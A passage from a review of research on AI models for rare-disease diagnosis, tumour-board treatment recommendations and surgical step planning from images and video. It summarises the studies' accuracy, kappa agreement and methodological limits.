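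That argument is weaker than it sounds because some terms in Orphanet belong to more than 1,000 diseases, so among 128 terms, at least one match with the right disease is almost certain. The other result is partly evidence against it. Patients whose disease a model found had many more terms in common with that disease's profile than patients whose disease it missed. Some of the missed patients may not have had the characteristic findings, or their doctors may not have recorded them.

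The reference answers are also a problem, because a disease that appears in a discharge note may not be the one the doctors were investigating. A man who has known since childhood that he has haemophilia, a rare bleeding disorder, might go into hospital with pneumonia. His summary would list fever, cough, low oxygen and the side effects of his antibiotics. No doctor could work out haemophilia from these, but the benchmark would count a model's failure to do so as a miss. Nobody has counted how many of the 192 diseases are like this, so the top-10 score of 40.1% is a poor estimate of how models would do on patients whose doctors are looking for a diagnosis.

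The team tested only open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and fed them lists of terms without dates or severity. Stronger models have done better with whole notes, as in the Peking Union Medical College Hospital test described earlier, where two of them reached a top-5 accuracy of about 62%. Those patients came from a different hospital, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the models from that of the records. A direct test of clutter would give a model the same patients' records with and without the irrelevant findings.

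### Patients whom doctors could not diagnose

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is an American programme for patients whose conditions other doctors have failed to explain. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) studied 90 of its patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who had received a diagnosis, half of them after more than 7.6 years. The models read the network's standard intake summary, which covers the patient's history, family history and earlier tests, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025).

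GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 12 of the 90 patients (13.3%), and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for nine (10.0%). The network's own doctors had reached the exact diagnosis by clinical review for five (5.6%). If lists that named the right condition but the wrong genetic subtype are also counted, GPT-4o helped in 21 cases and Llama in 15. Each GPT-4o list cost three cents and took five seconds.

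GPT-4o's lead over the doctors was statistically significant, but the test treated the doctors' rate as exactly 5.6%. With five successes in 90, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The doctors also reviewed some of these patients as early as 2016, while GPT-4o was trained on papers published years later, including any that first described the patient's disease. The result is still encouraging, because a list that solves even one case in eight in this group is worth the three cents it costs. But GPT-4o's 13.3% is below its top-1 accuracy of about 20% on published cases, even though here the correct diagnosis counted if it appeared anywhere on the list.

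Shyr and colleagues published an example of a patient with personality changes, cognitive decline, shrinkage of the front of the brain, several concussions and a family history of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The model offered only three diagnoses, which were frontotemporal dementia, ALS and brain damage from repeated concussions. It treated the lack of a clear family history as evidence against frontotemporal dementia. Yet variants in *C9orf72* can cause either this dementia or ALS in members of the same family, and the model had recommended testing that gene for both.

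### Models that ask questions or order tests

Some newer systems ask for more findings when they have too few, as a doctor would. HPOQuest, which Zaripova and colleagues built around the open model Qwen2.5-32B, starts from three phenotype terms and ranks the diseases in its catalogue. It then asks about findings that are common in the top-ranked diseases and unusual in others, updates the ranking after each confirmed finding, and stops after at most 20 questions. In the tests, a program answered from the patient's record and treated unrecorded findings as absent.

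On one collection of 40 patients, the questions raised top-1 accuracy to 35%, from 5% for DeepRare given the same three terms. On the other three collections, which total 1,082 patients, the gains were small or absent, and on the largest the score fell from 33.2% to 27.6%.

Zaripova and colleagues found that questions helped most when the right disease was already among the catalogue's 15 best matches for the three starting terms. This was true for only 204 of the 1,122 patients. In the case of the student with the tremor, such a system would be unlikely to ask about rings in the cornea unless Wilson disease was already a candidate.

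Other systems order tests and track the cost. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) describes one called MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of physicians deciding what to request and when to commit to a diagnosis. In *GraphDx* (2026), three language models working step by step often ordered too many tests. Adding a map of diseases and findings, plus a program that scores the evidence and plans the next test, raised the success rate from 50–68% to 79–93% and cut test costs by 20–54%.

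These systems go beyond zero-shot use, but an unaided model can also suggest a test. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview which test to order next in 136 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% of them. That is far above the 39% to 51% that Chai and Zomorrodi measured, partly because the journal's cases had already narrowed the problem and the physicians judged one proposed plan rather than a complete set of suitable tests.

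## Choosing an operation from the written record

Tumour boards work largely from documents, such as referrals and scan and pathology reports. Language models can read the same documents, so researchers have asked them to decide whether to operate, when, and how much to remove. On broad choices, such as whether to offer surgery or palliative care, leading models of 2025 and 2026 have agreed with boards in roughly 80% to 95% of cases. They agree less on how extensive an operation should be, and they often miss patients who need something other than the standard plan.

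### Cohen's kappa

Simple agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If a board operates on 90% of its patients, a program that always answers "operate" will agree with it 90% of the time without reading a single record. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

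Suppose a board and a model each recommend surgery for half of the patients. If both chose at random, they would agree on 50% of patients. If they agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The program that always answers "operate" gets a kappa of zero.

By convention, researchers call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements alike, so recommending palliative care for a curable patient lowers a model's score no more than a minor difference in timing does.

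### How much to remove

Guidelines recommend a standard operation for most colorectal cancers, but surgeons may adapt it to the patient, for example by removing less tissue from someone frail. Yanagita, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Not Whether to Operate but How Far?*, tested whether seven open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, would make the same changes. They summarised what surgeons at two hospitals knew about 109 consecutive patients when choosing the operation. Preoperative conferences had changed the recommended operation for 44 of them (40.4%).

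With a plain prompt, the models agreed with the conference on 64.2% to 76.1% of patients, and kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.50. A model that always approved the standard operation would have agreed on 59.6%, only five patients fewer than the weakest model. Qwen3.6 had the highest kappa, but with so few patients its true value could plausibly be from 0.33 to 0.67.

These figures probably measure only whether a model recognised that the operation needed changing. No model named the right one of the four kinds of change for more than 14 of the 44 patients who needed a change. If the figures also required the right kind, a model that got every other patient correct would score at most 72.5%, which is below the top score.

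The researchers could control the length of reasoning in only two of the seven models, and longer reasoning did not improve agreement in either. They also wrote a prompt that led the model through three checks based on surgeons' reasoning. This prompt raised kappa in the three weakest models and lowered it in the two strongest. One possible explanation is that the summaries lacked the facts that had led the conference to change the plan, in which case the models could not have recovered them by reasoning.

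Thyroid surgery involves two linked choices: how much of the gland to remove and which lymph nodes to take with it. In *ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and DeepSeek R1 in preoperative decision-making for thyroid surgery*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the three models a card with six kinds of information on each of 123 patients and compared their answers with those of a five-surgeon team.

| Model | Same choice on the thyroid | Same choice on the lymph nodes | Same choice on both |
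|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.5% (kappa 0.54) | 79.7% (0.74) | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.8% (0.48) | 69.1% (0.62) | 48.0% |
| Gemini Advanced | 67.5% (0.55) | 35.0% (0.19) | 24.4% |

The last column matters most to a patient because one operation includes both choices. Gemini tended to choose operations that left in place lymph nodes the surgeons would have removed, and it matched the surgeons on both choices for only 6 of the 83 patients with cancer. Part of that gap may reflect national practice, because the surgeons followed Chinese guidelines and routinely removed nearby nodes in cancer patients even without signs of spread. Guidelines elsewhere recommend this less often.

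### Different answers to the same question

When Yanagita and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS twice with identical settings, its answers differed for 20 of the 109 patients. For each of those patients, at least one of the two answers must have differed from the conference's. A surgeon who ran the model once would not know which patients these were.

Researchers can unintentionally hide this instability. Zou and colleagues asked each model repeatedly until it gave the same answer twice in a row, and recorded that answer as its decision. If a model gave one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, this rule would record the more common answer in about 81% of attempts and the other in 19%, and either would look like a stable decision. Reporting how often the first two answers differed would be more informative.

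### Who needs chemotherapy before surgery

Timing is especially difficult in pancreatic cancer, because surgeons may be able to remove a tumour that involves major blood vessels only after chemotherapy. Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology*, tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 42 newly diagnosed patients in Munich. They gave the model each patient's history, scan reports and pathology findings, after removing the tumour board's decision and any mention of planned treatment. The model had to choose surgery, chemotherapy with a view to surgery, or palliative treatment, which the board had chosen for 12, 7 and 23 patients respectively.

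| Prompt | Agreement with the board | Patients needing chemotherapy first whom the model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot | 66.7% | 1 of 7 |
| Zero-shot with the task and options defined | 78.6% | 0 of 7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of seven runs | 78.6% | 0 of 7 |
| Four worked examples per option (30 patients) | 56.7% | 3 of 3 |

The two prompts with the best overall scores missed every patient who needed chemotherapy first. With worked examples in the prompt, the model made the opposite error and recommended chemotherapy first for 12 patients who did not need it. Kappa does not reflect the missed patients either. For the prompt with definitions, it is about 0.60, close to the level that researchers call substantial agreement.

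With that prompt, the model assigned five of the seven patients to palliative treatment and two straight to surgery. One of the five had a tumour 2.6 cm across that completely encircled several major vessels but had not spread to other organs. The board hoped to shrink it and operate later, while the model classed it as impossible ever to remove completely. Another patient had unexplained spots in the spleen and lung. The board did not treat them as proven spread, but the model's output listed them as a reason against attempting a cure. Palliative treatment may begin with drugs similar to those used to shrink a tumour before surgery, but a patient labelled palliative may never get the later scan that surgeons use to reconsider an operation.

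Seven patients are too few to measure the failure precisely, and detecting none of them is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 41%. The problem may also be specific to this model and its prompts. In *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* (Gehrisch, Kirkgöz et al., 2026), GPT-4 was given the written referrals of 45 patients in Hamburg and agreed with the tumor board on 9 of the 10 who needed chemotherapy first. Overall agreement was 73.3% (kappa 0.64).

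GPT-4 did worst when the board wanted more tests before deciding, agreeing in only three of six cases. According to the CT report, one patient's images were too poor to tell whether surgeons could remove the tumour. The board asked for a new scan, but GPT-4 recommended operating.

### Leading commercial models

*Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match with specialists, in a test of ChatGPT-5.2 on pancreatic cancer patients at a Chinese hospital. Given five broad options for first treatment, the model chose the same one as the multidisciplinary team for 119 of 125 patients (95.2%). These matches included all 38 patients with tumours on the borderline for surgery, a group that Llama handled badly in Munich.

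The stage of a pancreatic cancer largely determines the broad type of first treatment, so a simple flowchart might have scored nearly as well as the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test one. They also left out 144 of the 269 patients whom the board had discussed, keeping only those with complete records. If the model had agreed with the board on 70% of the omitted patients, its overall agreement would have been about 82%.

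In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 agreed with a German board on 78% to 87% of 100 patients with gastrointestinal cancers, depending on the prompt. Agreement was 95% to 100% for oesophageal cancers but 65% to 80% for colorectal cancers. The team also told GPT-5 to answer as a surgeon, a medical oncologist or a radiation oncologist. Its vocabulary changed to suit the role, but it gave the same recommendation in all three roles in 72 cases. Asking one model to play several specialists is therefore a poor substitute for a board, where the specialists bring different knowledge.

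The most detailed comparison covers breast cancer. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a Romanian team on eight decisions for each of 86 patients. The model could search the web, so this was not strictly a zero-shot test. It agreed with the team on 90.8% of all decisions and 85.8% of the surgical ones.

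| Decision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the lymph nodes in the armpit | 93.0% | 0.86 |
| Removing part or all of the breast | 87.2% | 0.74 |
| Reshaping the breast during the operation | 82.6% | 0.65 |
| Reconstructing the breast | 80.2% | 0.60 |
| Chemotherapy before surgery | 83.7% | 0.67 |
| Radiotherapy, hormone treatment and targeted drugs | 100% each | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they look. For drug treatment and radiotherapy, the researchers based the reference answers on international guidelines, had a surgeon confirm the answers, and prompted the model to follow the same guidelines. The chemotherapy figure is also unreliable, because the summaries stated whether the patient had already received chemotherapy.

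Each surgical plan consists of four decisions. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the team on 49 decisions. Its plan matched the team's on all four for between 43% and 80% of patients, depending on how the disagreements were spread among patients.

Agreement generally falls as the question becomes more detailed. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* shows this most clearly, though with only 17 patients. In that prospective test, Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 cases but named the same first treatment in only 6. So the gap between the 95.2% for pancreatic cancer and the much lower figures for bowel surgery may be due more to the questions than to the models.

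### An exam in surgery

*SurgiQ* (Al-Naji, Fazzari and colleagues, 2026) tested surgical knowledge without patients. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 13,055 four-option questions, mostly from surgical textbooks, and 35 open-weight models answered them in June 2026. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from 2024, scored highest at 68.1%, ahead of most models with extra medical training. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the longest option would score 40%.

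The team examined 100 wrong answers from one medical model. In 39, the model had picked a reasonable option that was not the best one, and in 34 it had mishandled a question asking which option did not apply. The models differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B was slightly underconfident, while Meerkat-70B, a medical model, was overconfident by an average of 12 percentage points.

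Surgeons scored 89.1% on a subset of 300 questions, against 51.3% for the best model, but that comparison is unfair to the models because 100 of the questions were chosen after every model had missed them. The main test probably underestimates newer systems too. It included no commercial models, and it scored each model on the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, so the models could not reason step by step. Physicians who checked a sample of the questions judged only 92% of the official answers correct.

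Even a perfect score would not show that a model can plan an operation. The exam gives four possible answers and, in about 60 words, the facts needed to choose between them. A surgeon has to think of the options, notice what is missing from the record, put the steps in order and prepare for surprises. The answer to one SurgiQ question, on the standard treatment for mild gallstone pancreatitis, is to remove the gallbladder during the same hospital stay. A model could answer correctly and still fail to detect that a particular patient's heart is too weak for the anaesthetic.

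### What a written summary leaves out

Models and boards sometimes disagree because the board knows more. Gehrisch and colleagues traced 3 of GPT-4's 12 disagreements to faulty referrals. One referral did not mention that the patient had already had three failed biopsies, so GPT-4 recommended a biopsy. Another listed a high blood level of a tumour marker, but the level had returned to normal after doctors drained a blocked bile duct. The board chose surgery, while GPT-4 chose chemotherapy. A third wrongly stated that the cancer had spread.

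Four kinds of information are especially likely to be missing or incomplete:

- **Fitness.** All 45 Hamburg referrals gave a standard score for general fitness, but only one recorded weight loss. That score says little about whether a patient can recover from a long operation.
- **Anatomy.** A scan report gives the radiologist's conclusions, and a surgeon may need the images to judge whether a vessel can be rebuilt. The breast cancer summaries contained no scan reports at all, only details such as tumour size. Models that read the images themselves have other weaknesses, which the next section covers.
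- **Patient preference.** None of the Hamburg referrals recorded what the patient wanted. Preference matters a great deal in breast reconstruction, where GPT-5.5 agreed with the team least often.
- **Local skill.** The right operation depends partly on what the hospital's surgeons do well and which trials are open. The Munich board treated some patients with limited spread as candidates for later surgery because they were in a trial, which a general model could not know.

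Better records would not remove all the disagreements. In Hamburg, the referrals were about as complete when GPT-4 and the board agreed as when they disagreed, although 45 patients may have been too few to reveal a difference. The researchers found no clear cause for five of the 12 disagreements.

### How far boards agree with one another

Boards do not always make the same decision twice about the same patient, although the studies above treat the board's decision as the right answer. In *Intra-observer agreements in multidisciplinary team assessments of pancreatic cancer patients*, Kirkegård, Al-Saiddi and colleagues (2021) sent six European boards the scans and clinical details of 18 patients whom the boards had assessed two years earlier. The boards chose the same treatment as before 46% of the time, and reached the same view on whether surgeons could remove the tumour 53% of the time.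 One board recommended surgery for 56% of the patients in the first round and 6% in the second.

Some of that change was probably progress. Over those two years, several boards began to favour chemotherapy before surgery, and three of the hospitals were taking part in trials of it. A model scored against the first round of decisions would have lost marks for following the newer practice.

Boards also differ from one another. Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues (2020), in *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, gave 11 Dutch lung cancer boards the same 10 patients. Agreement on treatment was 57.3%, with a kappa of 0.44. That kappa is slightly below the best colorectal result for a model, but this does not show that the model matches the boards. The Dutch researchers chose patients who were hard to assess, while the colorectal patients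 were consecutive, and the two studies calculated kappa differently.

A single surgeon may be a fairer comparison for a model than a board. *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board* followed 216 patients at one hospital, where the board replaced the surgeon's initial plan in 25.0% of cases and added to it in another 38.4%. It switched between curative and palliative treatment in only five cases. Surgeons, like models, agree with boards more often on the broad aim of treatment than on the details. The best colorectal models also disagreed with the conference for about a quarter of patients, although they were tested on a narrower question.

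None of the comparisons between models and boards followed patients to see whether those whose treatment matched the model's advice lived longer or had fewer complications. Patients also do not always receive the treatment their board recommends; in *Breast Cancer Multi-Disciplinary Team Meetings in a Resource-Constrained System*, 88% of 556 patients did. Dindelegan and colleagues used the operation that surgeons performed as their reference, so a patient's change of mind could count as an error by the model.

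Researchers could learn more by asking specialists to judge each disagreement without knowing which plan came from the model, as Brodeur and colleagues did for emergency diagnoses. The specialists would sometimes prefer the model's plan. In the head and neck test, the board saw the models' recommendations after making its own 17 decisions, and it changed one because a model had pointed out an examination that nobody had yet done.

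## Planning the approach and steps from images and video

A tumour board decides from documents that other people have written, but nobody writes down what the camera shows during an operation, so a model advising the surgeon would have to work from the images. Vision-language models still do this badly. In the most detailed test, on recorded stomach operations, the best model correctly identified the current step less than 40% of the time. Even when researchers told it the step, about half of its plans for finishing that part of the operation broke the surgeons' rules.

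### What the surgeon has to read from the picture

In keyhole gallbladder removal, for example, the surgeon has to clip and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery, but the main bile duct runs close by and can look much like the duct to be cut. Cutting it by mistake is one of the most serious complications of the operation. Surgeons therefore clear away fat and other tissue until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder, a check called the critical view of safety.

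A model advising on the next step must recognise the structures in the image, judge how far the operation has progressed, and propose a step that is safe at that point. Clipping the duct is dangerous until the surgeon has checked the anatomy, but images from just before and just after the check may look nearly identical. The stage is hard to judge because surgeons repeat steps, go back to stop bleeding and spend a long time looking for a structure. A similar problem arises before the operation when a model chooses a route to a tumour from scans.

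### How errors build up over a plan

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole plan right 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, that rises to about 82%. Getting 90% of plans fully right would require about 99.5% accuracy per step.

The calculation is misleading when errors are not independent. With the same 95% accuracy per step, 95% of plans would be fully right if all the errors fell on the same 5% of patients, perhaps those with unusual anatomy, but none would be if every plan contained exactly one wrong step. One error can also cause others, because a model that mistakes an open clamp for a closed one will plan every later step on that false assumption.

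Many errors are recoverable. A surgeon who asks for one step at a time can reject a bad suggestion, and the next image gives the model the true state of the operation. If the surgeon caught four errors in five, the figure for 20 steps would rise from 36% to about 82%. Correction helps only if someone notices the error before an irreversible cut. The calculation also assumes each step has one right answer. Surgeons can often work in several safe orders, so a model marked against only one will appear to make more errors than it does.

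### Choosing a route to a brain tumour

Tseng and Wang (2026), in *Feasibility of Large Language Models for Neurosurgical Approach Planning*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 59 brain tumours from a public MRI collection, each with an invented clinical summary. They first asked for a surgical approach from the text alone, then added MRI images in the same conversation and asked again. Twenty-two neurosurgeons, half of them trainees, rated the recommendations without knowing which model had produced them.

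The surgeons judged 76.7% of the text-based recommendations appropriate (a rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale), and 72.4% of those made with the images. Most of the drop came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, with 78.2% of its recommendations rated acceptable.

Acceptability varied more with the type of tumour than with the choice of model. It was 87.4% for pituitary tumours, which surgeons usually reach by a standard route through the nose. It was lowest, at 56.5%, for tumours within the brain tissue but near its surface, where the route depends on which neighbouring areas control speech or movement and a surgeon would most want a second opinion.

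The result for images is hard to interpret. The written summaries presumably gave the tumour's location, since the text-only answers could not otherwise have been so accurate, and the scans would then have added little. The question with images also always came second, after the model had already given an answer.

The raters also agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.27 overall and 0.44 among specialists. With so much disagreement, a plan from an experienced colleague might not have scored much above 77% either. Trainees rated the models lower than specialists did, yet they reported that a recommendation had influenced their own choice 26.6% of the time, against 15.0% for specialists.

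### What models recognise in surgical video

The broadest early test is *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* (Rau, Endo and colleagues, 2025), which covered 11 models, 17 tasks and 13 collections of surgical images and video. It scored most tasks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real items it finds.

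GPT-4o did best overall. On one collection of gallbladder operations, it scored 0.34 for recognising instruments, while a program trained on that collection scored 0.62. The trained program's advantage shrank on recordings from elsewhere, and GPT-4o overtook it at recognising instruments. Adding up to five labelled examples per category to the prompt helped, and more than tripled GPT-4o's score on the critical view of safety.

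Tasks that involved space or time stayed hard. Few models could mark where an instrument was, and giving them examples made them worse at it. Every model scored below 0.1 at sorting short clips into 15 hand movements, such as pulling a suture with both hands. GPT-4o could often identify the kind of error in a clip but not when the error began and ended. Qwen2-VL scored higher on timing but often gave the same answer whatever the clip.

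Models also did much better on familiar operations. GPT-4o could recognise when the surgeon bags the gallbladder, probably because the plastic bag is easy to see, but it scored below 0.03 on some phases of gastric bypass. Newer models show the same gap. *SurgAtlas* (Bellos, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47 for recognising the phases of gallbladder removal and 0.22 for gastric bypass, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.36 and 0.13.

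Bellos and colleagues also compared keyhole surgery with open surgery, which most earlier collections left out. On 2,890 questions that two surgical residents had checked, GPT-5.1 got 40.4% right for keyhole operations and 37.0% for open ones. On questions about the order of steps or what comes next, its score fell from 40.8% for keyhole to 32.9% for open surgery. The models saw only four frames from each clip, which made questions about order harder than they needed to be.

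A model can also score respectably without recognising anything. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested 17 models on seven kinds of operation. The best model named the surgical phase correctly 24.8% of the time, while always giving the most common phase would have scored 29.9%. For the critical view of safety, three models reached 71.2% accuracy with a kappa of zero, the same result as giving every case the most common marks.

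GPT-4o-mini made the more dangerous error on that check, often marking criteria as met when the experts had not, and it scored only 15.6%. No model's kappa exceeded 0.08. The only proprietary models in the test were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small, so the results don't show what the leading systems can do.

Experts do not always agree on this check either. Gao, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models*, found that the surgeons who rated one collection disagreed on at least one of the three criteria in 63% of the test frames.

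*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) compared models with surgeons. The team, led by researchers at the surgical robot maker Intuitive Surgical, wrote questions from narrated teaching videos and discarded those that models could answer without the video. Six surgeons then checked the remaining questions, leaving 340. Surgeons answered 64.9% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.2% and GPT-5.1 46.8%. Guessing would give about 15%. Even after the filtering, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 31.8% correctly without the video, so the video added about 20 points to its score.

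Predicting the next step was among the hardest question types for the models. Surgeons answered only 54.8% of these questions correctly, which suggests that more than one next step is often reasonable after a short clip.

### Predicting the next action from one frame

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on this task alone in *SAP-Bench*. They cut recordings of 74 gallbladder removals into 1,226 clips, each showing one of five actions: dissecting, pulling tissue aside, clipping, sealing with heat or suctioning. Each model received the single frame just before a clip began, plus written guidance on the procedure and its safety rules, and suggested up to three next actions in order.

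OpenAI's o1 had the highest top-1 accuracy on frames from CholecT50, at 36.8%, and GPT-4o had the highest on frames from the other source, HeiChole, at 59.2%. But dissection is so common that a program that always answered "dissection" would have done about as well. If each operation's first clip had no test frame, as the counts of clips and frames imply, dissection was the right answer for 37% to 44% of the CholecT50 frames and 58% to 63% of the HeiChole frames.

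The team also tried a relaxed rule that accepted either the recorded next action or the one after it. This raised GPT-4o's score on CholecT50 from 34.6% to 67.4%, but it would also have helped the program that always answers "dissection". For a sample of frames, two surgeons chose the action they would have taken themselves. GPT-4o's first suggestion matched a single surgeon's choice 38.3% of the time and at least one of the two surgeons' choices 58.5% of the time. Some of the answers counted as errors were therefore choices another surgeon would have made, although accepting two answers out of five also makes a lucky match more likely.

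Removing the written guidance lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 to 7 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 5 to 12, but made no consistent difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The main limitation of the test is that a single frame doesn't show what the surgeon has already done, and no guidance could make up for that.

### Why a recorded operation is a poor answer key

SAP-Bench scores a model against what one surgeon did on one day. Researchers often score longer plans similarly, by how closely the model's list of steps resembles the recorded one. *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), first released in January as *SurgGoal*, argues that this measures the wrong thing. The recorded surgeon may have skipped a safety step, and a different order of steps may have been just as safe.

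In a gastric bypass, the surgeon makes a small pouch from the top of the stomach and joins it to the small intestine. A collection of 140 recorded bypasses divides the operation into 11 phases and 45 steps. Two experienced surgeons turned the requirements implicit in the collection's annotation guide into explicit rules. For each phase, the rules specify which steps are required, which others are allowed, and which steps must come before others.

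In one phase, the surgeon tests the new join for leaks by passing a tube into the pouch, clamping the bowel beyond the join and injecting dye. The clamp must come before the dye, or the dye runs on down the bowel and the test is invalid. The surgeon may also stop bleeding or rinse the area, but only after clamping.

Suppose the reference plan lists only the four core steps, and a program scores similarity as 1 minus the ratio of the number of edits to the length of the longer plan.

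- A plan that adds rinsing and stopping a bleed after the clamp obeys every rule. It needs two edits in six steps and scores 0.67.
- A plan that leaves out the final inspection makes the test useless. It needs one edit in four steps and scores 0.75.

With the pass mark of 0.7 that Li and colleagues used, the safe plan fails and the useless one passes.

To see how common such mistakes are, the team assembled 191 valid plans and 199 that broke at least one rule. They tried three similarity scores and used language models as judges.

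| Scoring method | Valid plans accepted | Plans with steps in the wrong order accepted | Plans with unsuitable steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 18.8% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Shared steps (Jaccard) | 40.3% | 53.5% | 14.7% |
| Relative order of steps | 93.2% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 99.5% | 88.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 97.4% | 81.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 61.8% | 19.7% | 2.9% |

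The Jaccard score accepted wrongly ordered plans more often than valid ones. Edit distance rejected most plans of every kind, and relative order accepted most of them. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were good at spotting steps that did not belong but missed most ordering errors.

The judges' instructions explain part of that pattern. The prompt listed the allowed and required steps for each phase, so the judges could largely look up whether a step was unsuitable. It also told them to reject a plan for its order only if that order made the phase impossible to complete. The results therefore show only that these models missed most dangerous orders under lenient instructions, not that they cannot recognise them.

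### Weak perception and weak planning

Li and colleagues then used the rules to score ten open-weight vision-language models on 5,032 clips from the same operations. Each clip showed one step and lasted up to ten minutes. The models had to list the steps still needed to finish the current phase, name the next phase and plan its steps.

The team gave the models progressively more help. At first, each model received the clip, the current phase, the steps already completed and the full list of step names, and had to work out the current step itself. Next, the team told it the current step. They then added a list of which steps belong to which phase, a written description of every phase and step, or both. The table shows the share of plans that broke no rule for a large medical model, Lingshu-32B, and a small general one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

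| What the model received | Lingshu-32B, current phase | Lingshu-32B, next phase | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, current phase | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, next phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, phase and completed steps | 31.1% | 46.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, plus the current step | 51.1% | 40.7% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Current step and list of steps by phase | 71.1% | 70.5% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| Current step and descriptions | 49.7% | 52.8% | 14.0% | 11.5% |
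| Current step, list and descriptions | 70.3% | 82.1% | 55.0% | 60.8% |

At the first level, Lingshu-32B identified the current step in 39.4% of clips, the best result among the ten models. A clinician-led review found two common causes of error. Models misclassified long stretches of searching as the next step of the operation, and when a surgeon repeated a step, such as stapling, the models often predicted that the phase had moved on or finished.

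When planning how to finish the current phase, Lingshu-32B produced invalid plans 69% of the time. Telling it the current step lowered that rate by 20 percentage points, and adding a list of the steps in each phase lowered it by another 20. The remaining 29% of plans were invalid even with both pieces of information. Li and colleagues conclude that video understanding is the main constraint on planning from start to finish. But in their results, the list of steps helped Lingshu-32B as much as the current step did, and it helped the small models far more.

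The list supplies part of the answer, since the rules reject any step that does not belong to the phase. Its success therefore shows that the models lacked or did not use knowledge of the operation's structure, but is weaker evidence of whether they can reason about order. Descriptions alone helped much less, and they distracted small models when combined with the list. The highest score in the study, 89.2%, came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B planning the next phase with both the list and the descriptions. If each of the 11 phases independently had that chance of a valid plan, a plan for the whole operation would be valid about 28% of the time.

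The test does not cleanly separate perception from planning. Telling Lingshu-32B the current step lowered its score on the next phase from 46.5% to 40.7%, which better perception should not do. The model also chose which phase came next, and the researchers did not score that choice, so a valid plan for the wrong phase earned credit. For the current phase, they checked the model's plan together with the steps the recorded surgeon had already completed, so no plan could pass if the surgeon had already broken a rule.

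The prompts may also have lowered the scores. They included instructions not to copy a reference list and, in some versions, to offer a varied sequence, even though the standard order would often be the safest answer.

A developer could avoid some of the perception problem by using a separate program to handle perception. In *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026), one model recognises the basic actions and GPT-4o predicts the next action from the last five clips.

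### The newest models

Li and colleagues did not test any proprietary models as planners, but Gao and colleagues did in November 2026, using questions drawn from 18 surgical and clinical video collections. Gao's team gave each model one worked example, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

They first looked for ways to answer the questions without the video. On gastric bypass recordings from the collection that Li and colleagues used, a clip's position within its recording was enough to identify the right step in 37% of questions, compared with 7% for always choosing the most frequent step. Lingshu-32B's 39.4% is hardly better than position alone, and the phase and completed steps in its prompt gave similar hints. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions, but Li and colleagues did not run their models without video, which would have shown how much it helped.

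Gao and colleagues removed the position and other hints from their own questions. The table separates results for recognition questions, which mostly ask for the current or next phase, step or action, from results for sequence questions, which ask for a series of steps. The team scored the sequence answers by their similarity to the recording.

| Model | Recognition and next-step questions | Step sequences |
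|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.0% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.8% | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.7% | 21.8 |
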